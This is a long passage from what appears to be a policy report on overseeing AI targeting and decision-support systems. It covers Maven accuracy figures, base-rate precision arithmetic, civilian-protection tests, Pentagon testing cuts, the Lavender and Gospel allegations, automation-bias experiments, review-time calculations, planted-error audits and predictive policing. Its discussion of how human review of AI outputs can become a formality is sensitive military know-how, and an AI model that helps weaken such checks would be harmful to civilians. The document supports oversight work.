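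The directive leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, so reviewers have little to measure a system against. The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term and that the right level depended on the weapon and the setting. It added that human judgment did not require manual control of the weapon. Some flexibility is justified because a ship's gun may have seconds to hit an incoming missile, and an operator who had to approve each shot could lose the ship. But nobody can check a standard that varies with every system unless the reviewers record which level they chose for each one and why.

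On 5 June 2026, President Trump used a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to order a rewrite of the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum gave the department 90 days and required a yearly review afterwards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was therefore 3 September, but by early December no public report of a new text had appeared.

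The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and kept it private. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, reports on a new edition of the military's targeting doctrine that the department had approved that April without announcing it. The document, which is unclassified but not public, describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

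A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). When a text appears, the passages on these subjects are the first to compare with the 2023 version. The definitions come next, because a weapon that falls outside them also does not go through the senior reviews. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them. Any update should define where decision support ends, particularly for software that sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer.

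### What the Maven accuracy figures measured

Few accuracy figures for military targeting software are public. According to the best-known figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* credits these figures to Bloomberg. The Bloomberg feature dates from the end of February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduced its opening. The figures therefore describe models from early 2024 at the latest, and articles are wrong to present them as Maven's current performance.

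Some retellings also change what the numbers measured. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 60% and 84% but applies them to "objects" in general rather than to tanks, and it describes the humans as analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A tank has a distinctive shape, so a rate for tanks is a poor guide to how well the software recognises a pickup truck or a man with a rifle.

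A week after Maven's first combat trials began in December 2017, its algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits the news site Defense One. That is higher than the 2024 figure, but the two come from different tasks, and the later one covered several kinds of imagery, so the difference does not mean that Maven got worse.

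*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps did much to turn Maven into a working tool. In a 2020 exercise, according to OODA Loop, the software scanned satellite pictures and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Such an exercise can show that each step works, but it gives little information about whether the system would spare civilians, because a disused tank is an unusually clear target.

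No newer public accuracy figure for Maven has surfaced, and the most recent performance claim is about speed. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the Pentagon says that its civilian-protection centre added a "civilian environment layer" to the platform and developed an AI assistant, and that these cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an army exercise. Nobody independent has verified the claim. Even if it is true, staff could have made more mistakes while working faster.

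The 60% figure is the share of real tanks that the software identified. It also leaves out how many other things the software called tanks. A program that labeled every vehicle in the picture a tank would score 100% on this measure.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

The missing half matters most when real targets are rare. Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, 10,000 of whom (1%) belong to an armed group. It detects 90% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

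| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-members | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people flagged, 9,000 are members. The precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is therefore 9,000 divided by 58,500, or about 15%. More than five out of six people on the list are false positives. Yet the system classified 949,500 of the million people correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, even though a program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

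The result follows from the size of the two groups. Five per cent of a very large number of non-members is more than 90% of a small number of members. In general, if *p* is the share of members in the population, *d* the share of members detected and *f* the share of non-members wrongly flagged:

precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the same system screened a group in which 10% were members, its precision would rise to about 67%. If only one person in a thousand were a member, its precision would fall below 2%. A test on a sample that is half fighters and half civilians would give a precision of about 95%, but a commander could learn almost nothing from that figure about how the system would perform in a city.

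Two changes can raise precision. The developer could reduce false flags, but would have to cut their rate from 5% to about 0.1% to reach 90% precision in the original example. Alternatively, the force could require a second source of evidence. If that source had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both sources would flag 8,100 members and 2,475 non-members, and precision would be about 77%. Independence is hard to achieve, however. If both sources draw on the same phone records, a man who bought a second-hand phone from a fighter may look suspicious in both.

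An overseer should therefore ask for all four counts in the table and for the population they came from. Press reports put the error rate of Israel's Lavender system at about 10%, which could mean 10% of everyone screened or 10% of the people it marked. Error-rate standards in US Senate bills would also have to specify which rate they limit.

### What a civilian-protection test adds

Even a complete set of counts applies only to the conditions of the test, and armies mostly test against enemy equipment. To learn what a system would do to civilians, testers have to include civilians in the test scenarios.

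Testers can begin by checking whether the software mistakes ordinary behaviour for a threat. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after he had loaded water jugs into his car. US forces had taken the jugs for explosives, and a military investigation cited confirmation bias. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in southern Lebanon, also after the family had handled water jugs. Just Security suggests that software trained to detect car bombs may have flagged both cars, but concedes that outsiders can't know how the targets were chosen. These cases are therefore weak evidence about AI, but they are a good basis for a cheap test in which testers film people loading containers into cars and count how often the software flags them.

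Protected emblems are the easiest thing to test for. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and many aid groups also paint their own logos on vehicles. Just Security reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers. Just Security proposes a pass-or-fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Aid convoys need such a test because pattern-matching software can misclassify them as military, since they travel in organised columns, often in armoured vehicles, and stay in regular contact with armed groups to coordinate their movements.

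A test of whether the software recognizes humanitarian emblems and logos should use the sensors, altitudes and hours of a real operation, not just daylight photographs. When Israeli forces struck a marked World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza at night in April 2024, the Israeli military said its drone operators had been unable to see the logos on the roofs. Because fighters may misuse an emblem, software that detects one should send the case to a person for close examination rather than permanently rule out an attack.

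Testers need to check separately for problems caused by old data. Just Security traces the Maven Smart System to the search for car bombs, which have been rare in recent wars, and warns that patterns from that period may remain in a model unnoticed. Records of places also go out of date. Testers could plant an outdated entry, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and see whether the screen shows the age of the record and whether the reviewer asks about it.

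Performance can also change greatly from one place to another, as the drop from 60% to 30% in snow shows. Training data from the front line in Ukraine includes many lawful targets and few crowded markets. Just Security recommends that the commander in each theatre confirm, before deployment, that a system has passed tests for local civilian conditions and aid organisations. A named person would then be responsible for the claim that results from one war hold in another.

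Testers need to examine the software and its users together. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a test should cover the data, the screen, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work as well as the model. Testers could run an exercise that mixes a known number of false targets with real ones, and measure how many of the false ones reviewers catch at ten proposals an hour, then at a hundred. The pace has to be realistic. Shoker and Dorsey put the number of targets struck in Iran at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

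Language models need this kind of test even more, because their suppliers do not provide it. The companies largely set their own safety standards, and Shoker and Dorsey find that military decision support and international law are not among the subjects used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. A good score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of how a tired officer will respond to a confidently worded answer.

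Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. Commanders could reply that no exercise reproduces a war, and that delay also leads to deaths if the new tool would make fewer mistakes than the staff it assists. The second point is fair, and testing can settle it. Testers should give the same cases to a team with the software and a team without it, and decide in advance what result the software must reach. If the assisted team harms fewer simulated civilians at the same pace, the force has a strong case for fielding the tool. If the assisted team is only faster, the force should have to justify the extra errors that speed brings.

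The law may also require more as the technology improves. Commanders must take all feasible precautions, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that a tool which makes a new precaution feasible can raise the standard for judging an attack. By that argument, a force that could have trained its software to recognise ambulances but chose not to would find it harder to defend a later strike.

### The Pentagon's testing office

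The Pentagon already has an independent office that could demand such tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether new weapons work as intended before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most of the office.

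Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the forces' lethality, readiness and efficiency. In November 2025 he gave a broader reason for his overhaul of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that waiting years for equipment endangers soldiers more than receiving it with some faults. That can be true of a radio or a drone, but much of the risk from a fault in targeting software falls on civilians, who gain nothing from early delivery.

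The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop was partly due to programmes that had finished testing or that the department had cancelled or merged, not only to staff cuts. The office's limited oversight of fast-track purchases may matter more for software. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips many of the usual steps. Its staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires. GAO also found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

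GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as Breaking Defense reported in *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO did not identify any weapon to which this had already happened. This is not reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. Congress had told the testing office to report within 60 days on how the cuts affected its work, but the report had not arrived by May 2026.

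In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies were not fully consistent with good practice, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting feedback from users throughout. These practices are more important for software that changes every few weeks than for hardware such as a tank.

GAO then surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects in development, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and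 most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. But the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October.

An overseer should ask whether a targeting tool is on the testing office's list. If it is, the overseer should see the full test report, the pass mark the testers set beforehand, and every condition in which the tool failed. If it is not, the overseer should find out who tested it and whether that person worked for the supplier or the programme.

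### Ten-day legal reviews for counter-drone weapons

Legal review is also becoming faster. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to field anti-drone weapons faster. Lawyers are to finish their reviews "generally within 10 days after receipt of necessary information", according to the department's release, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, ExecutiveGov reports. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

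The department says it is responding to a surge of unauthorised drones over US bases and other sensitive sites. Hegseth called small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time" and blamed "self-imposed restrictions" for delay. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law.

A ten-day legal review may be enough for a jammer that lawyers have seen before, because the jammer attacks a machine, its effects are fairly well understood, and the ten days begin only when the lawyer has the necessary information. Ten days would be far too short for a new targeting model if testers still had to find out how often it mistakes civilians for fighters. Some counter-drone weapons fire automatically to defend a base under human supervision, and these may be exempt from the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. Checking them before use would then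 depend more on the ten-day legal review.

The memo also makes refusal harder than approval. An official who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Overseers would find written reasons useful for approvals as well as refusals.

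A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials are now to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also drops a sentence under which a deputy general counsel would have helped coordinate a review before fielding. This may be only a matter of office titles, since the correction removes references to that post, according to a footnote. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the deletion. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Congress should ask for copies of those reviews and the date each lawyer received the test results.

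## Judging whether human review of targets is real

Tests before fielding can show how a system and its users perform in an exercise. In a war, much depends on whether the people who approve targets can recognise a bad one and are free to refuse it. Governments cite this human review when legislators ask about AI targeting, so an overseer needs a way to find out whether it changes anything.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

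*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) contains the best-known allegations that human review was a formality. It is an investigation for the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and its partner +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run. It describes an Israeli system, Lavender, that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants.

Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many suspicious characteristics they matched, according to the summary in Fortune (2024). People with high scores went on a list of potential targets, which at one point held as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, so the software may have treated a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy.

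Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the list without thoroughly checking why the software had chosen a name or examining the raw intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One source called the staff a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. Intelligence staff reportedly got that figure by checking several hundred marked people by hand, so it seems to apply only to the people Lavender marked, not to everyone it screened. If the rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 had only a loose link to an armed group or none.

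Commanders, not the software, decided how many bystanders could die. According to the sources, in the first weeks they allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior member, and several times authorised more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The Conversation reports that another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family. If that is right, putting the wrong person on the list also endangered his household.

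The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities as targets instead of people. An earlier +972 report said it generated targets "almost automatically", and The Conversation quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory".

Abraham's account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with the software, according to the copy at Progressive Hub. He did not name them, and Fortune said it could not verify their claims. Their accounts are good evidence of what happened in their own units, but they may not have known how the rest of the army worked.

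The Israeli military has admitted only part of this. In November 2023 it described the Gospel on its website as a tool for producing targets quickly. According to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, it did not deny that Lavender exists. But in a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify each target and that officers assess expected civilian harm strike by strike. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, while +972's sources say the people often added nothing.

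Later reporting supports some of the allegations and casts doubt on others. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which is close to +972's figure for junior members. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but that its forces had acted lawfully. The claim that reviewers spent only seconds on each target is less secure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment discussed below, calls it "likely incorrect" in a footnote, citing a Washington Post investigation. The footnote suggests that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. That would shift responsibility from hurried reviewers to the commanders, but it would not make the list any more accurate.

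Human Rights Watch researched four Israeli digital tools in 2024, including Lavender and the Gospel. It found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which raises the risk to civilians. But its 2026 briefing relies on +972 for the 20-second review time, so it is not an independent source for that figure. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside the Israeli military has examined Lavender's logs. A cleared inspector could quickly settle the dispute over review times if given the times at which each reviewer opened and approved each name.

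### What experiments have found about automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the software gave no warning. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe two likely causes: people save mental effort by accepting a ready-made answer, and sharing a decision with a machine can make its consequences easier to bear. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

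Crews can kill people by mistake both when they rely on an automated system and when they reject its output. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews, whose routine favoured the automated settings, shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

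Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran one of the largest experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

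The chance of switching after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to rely on a machine. Participants were sometimes right to switch, so these figures are not rates of automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the original survey who had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those with correct advice.

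The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate algorithm aversion, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who were already right and had nothing to change. The comparison between the groups is also limited, since the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022. The researchers do not claim to have shown that military training caused the difference.

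Civilian participants deferred far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In its first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or ally, then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could not check its advice because the symbol was no longer visible. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance.

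Dobos and colleagues found almost the opposite. They showed 81 Australian officer trainees clips of people approaching friendly soldiers, some with labels that imitated AI object recognition. The labels were sometimes wrong, so trainees sometimes needed to trust their own eyes when deciding whether to shoot. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen their decisions.

The contrast suggests that people resist bad advice when they can see the evidence. A person reviewing a name and a score is more like Holbrook's participants than like the Australian trainees, because a picture does not show the relevant facts, such as a man's role in an armed group.

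The study closest to the Israeli dispute is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that more detailed information removed the gap. He says the team found no automation bias but urges caution, because this is one study with clear limits.

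This experiment is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically accept an AI's recommendations. But a reviewer who approves fewer AI targets may not be rejecting the right ones, and the participants knew that nobody would die. The effect of high stakes is uncertain. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment outside the military, participants facing higher stakes took longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

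None of these experiments can refute +972's account, because it mainly describes a policy. Its sources said that the army had told officers they could adopt the list. An officer who follows such an instruction may have no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies higher in the organization. An overseer should therefore read the written instructions before testing the reviewers.

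### What "meaningful human control" would require

Campaigners want a standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013 for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch now asks for it in all systems used in military operations, and says the systems' speed and scale must stay within users' cognitive capacities. The United States prefers its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require manual control.

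That difference matters for autonomous weapons but largely disappears for decision support, where a person already approves each target and the dispute is about how well they do it. "Appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful," which critics of the campaigners' phrase call vague, and a government could claim that a click meets either standard. According to Military Times, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Either phrase becomes useful only once a force states what its reviewers must be able to do.

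Reviewers need enough time to reach a judgement, and the order in which they see the evidence and the software's score also matters. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. Having enough time afterwards made people less likely to follow the suggestion blindly. A targeting screen could therefore show the evidence first and reveal the score only after the reviewer has recorded a view.

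Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a method that shortens the time for checks cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping them. This is persuasive when the force could have nominated fewer targets. It is weaker when the enemy's actions limit the time, for example when the enemy is preparing to fire a rocket.

Reviewers also need information that did not come from the software. Checking that a target is male provides some, but it only catches errors where the software has marked a woman and misses every man on the list who is not a fighter. A useful second source would be a recent human report, or imagery that an analyst examined before seeing the software's score.

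Competent reviewers know how the model fails. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make matters worse by moving people from suspicion to overconfidence. Training should include cases where the system was wrong. Reviewers of a very accurate system need this training too, because they get out of the habit of looking for errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools of varying accuracy.

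A reviewer must be able to reject a target without risking their career or missing a quota. One of Abraham's sources described commanders shouting for more targets. An overseer can look for rules that make rejecting a target harder than approving it, such as a form required only for rejections, and can interview reviewers without their commanders present.

Finally, the force must record each refusal, with the reason and the time spent. The refusal rate is hard to interpret without a separate estimate of the software's error rate, because a refusal rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. If 10% of nominations are wrong, careful reviewers should refuse about 100 in every 1,000. If they refuse only two, they are missing most of the errors.

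### How long it takes to review 1,000 nominations

The US credits AI-enabled systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to Shoker and Dorsey. The number of staff needed to review that many targets depends almost entirely on how long each review takes.

| Time per nomination | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 | Posts staffed round the clock |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.2 |
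| 5 minutes | 83 | 3.5 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 20.8 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 83.3 |

At 20 seconds per nomination, one person could approve the whole day's list in less than one eight-hour shift. At 30 minutes each, the force would need about 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 63 people a day working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for leave. Requiring two people to review each nomination independently would double these figures.

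Neither time is a legal standard, because the time needed depends on the target. Reviewing a tank in open desert may take two minutes, while reviewing a flat in a crowded building may take a day. But an overseer who knows the number of nominations and the number of reviewers can work out, without seeing any secret files, the longest average time reviewers could have spent on each nomination.

Careful review also conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying the software, which is to save labour. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A force that reviewed 1,000 nominations a day for half an hour each would need 63 reviewers on duty each day, about three times as many people as that Maven team. It could hire them and still save a great deal of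 labour, or it could nominate fewer targets. Otherwise, it would have to shorten the reviews.

### An audit with planted errors

A force that tests a system with planted false targets before fielding it can repeat the test regularly to audit its reviewers. Airport security services do something similar with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices. Targeting audits belong in exercises, because a planted error that reviewers missed in a real operation could kill someone.

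It could run as follows:

1. An outside panel writes 50 nominations that it knows to be wrong and seals the answers. In one, the target might be a civil defence worker whose phone contacts resemble a fighter's.
2. Exercise staff mix them with 950 sound nominations and send all 1,000 to the usual reviewers at a wartime pace.
3. The system logs what each reviewer opened, how long the review took, and the reason for each refusal.
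4. The panel counts how many of the 50 the reviewers refused, and how many of the 950 they refused by mistake.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 planted errors. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The detection rate is 60%, but 50 cases are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 46% to 72%. The panel could not tell from one such audit whether reviewers miss about 28% of the errors or 54%. With 500 planted errors and 300 caught, the interval would narrow to about 56% to 64%. Several exercises over a year could supply that many cases.

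The count of mistaken refusals matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the reviewers also refuse 10% of the sound nominations. If a real list of 1,000 contained 100 errors and the same rates applied, they would approve 810 sound targets and 40 wrong ones. Review would cut the share of errors from 10% to just under 5%, but it would still leave 40 mistaken attacks for each 1,000 nominations. A legislature could decide whether to accept that.

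The panel can also learn from how the reviewers caught the errors. If they refused the 30 cases after opening a second source, the force should give them more time to check second sources. If most refusals came from one experienced sergeant, the result depends on who is on shift, and the confidence interval is too narrow because 50 cases shared among a few reviewers are not 50 independent tests.

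The audit covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. If the force and the panel both wrongly believe that a certain pattern of phone calls indicates a militant, no planted case will reveal the error. The audit also does not show how many real nominations are wrong, so the overseer has to estimate that from investigated strikes. It works poorly for proportionality too. The panel can know that a target is a baker, but it has no correct answer to check against for how many neighbours' deaths would be excessive.

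Reviewers may also behave differently in an exercise than in war. Those who suspect an audit will check more carefully, while those who are exhausted or vengeful may check less carefully. In the example, one nomination in 20 is a planted error. If real errors are rarer, reviewers may get used to approving and miss more of them. The 60% is therefore more likely to overstate a unit's performance than to understate it, so a poor result is stronger evidence than a good one.

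### Whether earlier checks make up for a short final look

Defenders of quick approval say the last few seconds are only the end of a longer process. Analysts may have studied a building for months, and lawyers may have approved the category of target. The Israeli procedures described earlier include several stages and legal advice. On this view, the time taken for the final approval is a poor measure of how carefully a target was reviewed.

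This may well be true of deliberate targets, but it is less likely to be true of a list that software can extend by thousands of names in a few weeks. Earlier work counts as scrutiny of a target only if a person examined that particular target, used information other than the software's output, and passed the result to the final reviewer. A lawyer's approval of the use of Lavender in general does not count, because it did not involve checking any of the names.

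Software may also have shaped the earlier stages of targeting. Dorsey and Bo challenge the assumption that decision-support software merely augments human decisions, and examine its role across the whole targeting cycle. If one tool suggests the person, another confirms the address and a third estimates the civilian harm, several human approvals may all depend on the same mistaken phone record. Earlier checks can also go out of date, which may have contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, whose site had once been part of a military compound.

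The force can use its own records to add up the human minutes spent on each nomination at every stage. Without those records, an overseer can use a staffing table to calculate an upper limit on the average time per nomination. Suppose a cell of 60 people each work a 12-hour shift and together handle 1,000 nominations a day. Their 720 hours allow an average of at most 43 minutes per nomination across all stages, and any other work the cell does reduces that time. If a minister claims that each target received hours of study, the overseer can ask who did it and when.

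### Whether people would do better without the software

People working without the software also make terrible mistakes, and its defenders are right to insist that the two be compared fairly. Some results favour the software. In DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment, 97% of the attack plans produced by the best AI tools were viable, against 48% of those produced by human staff, according to Nellis Air Force Base. The human staff took about 19 minutes per plan, and the AI took less than one.

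The figures favour the tools because they compare the best ones with human staff in general. They also concern how to carry out an attack, so they do not show whether software is better at telling a fighter from a civilian. Speed does not guarantee quality either. In an earlier round, DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, but not all of them were workable (Breaking Defense, 2025).

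A lower error rate can still come with more deaths. Suppose that unaided staff nominate 50 targets a day and get 10% wrong, while a team with software nominates 1,000 and gets 5% wrong. The assisted team makes half as many mistakes per target, but 50 a day instead of 5. If the force would have attacked 1,000 targets a day anyway, at the unaided error rate, the software prevents 50 mistakes a day, but if it attacks that many only because the software found them, the software adds 45.

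Shereshevsky, writing with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, goes further and supposes that every target is lawful. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or process them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. When AI removes that limit, destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. Perfect human review would not prevent this, because the reviewers would correctly find each target lawful.

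As a remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender could respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

His argument is theoretical, and he says it is an open question whether an army fighting a hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without these tools. An overseer can gather some of the evidence by asking how many strikes were approved each month before the software arrived, and how many civilian deaths were expected from them.

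## Overseeing predictive policing and border risk systems

Outsiders have examined police forecasting tools much more closely than they have any military targeting system. In Chicago and Los Angeles, inspectors general searched the police databases. Researchers followed the people on one police list for a year, and journalists compared more than 23,000 forecasts with later crime reports. City councils and judges have also stopped some of these tools, but no outside body is known to have stopped a military targeting system.

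### Forecasts for places and scores for people

PredPol, a place-based system that its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021, marks boxes about 500 feet square on a map, and patrols visit them between emergency calls. The method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in a box at time *t*:

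rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's normal level of crime. Each earlier incident, at time tᵢ, adds an aftershock. θ sets the size of the aftershock and ω sets how quickly it fades. A car theft on Monday raises Tuesday's score more than next month's. The formula uses no information about individuals.

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a person-based system, counted how often police had arrested someone together with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim. The LASER programme in Los Angeles used a simple points system that gave people five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years.

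The European Union's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, is designed to compare visa-free travellers with risk indicators such as age range, nationality and occupation. The EU planned to launch it in late 2026. An officer examines any matches. An advisory board on fundamental rights can comment on the indicators but cannot veto them.

A wrong forecast for a place sends a patrol to a quiet street, which affects everyone there a little. When a system scores an individual wrongly, the effect is concentrated on that person and can carry over from one police encounter to the next. The person may never learn that the score exists.

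### How police records shape the next forecast

Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* explains that crime records are partly a record of what the police did. If police use a forecast to decide where to send officers, and what the officers find there goes into the next forecast, the system can end up confirming its own predictions.

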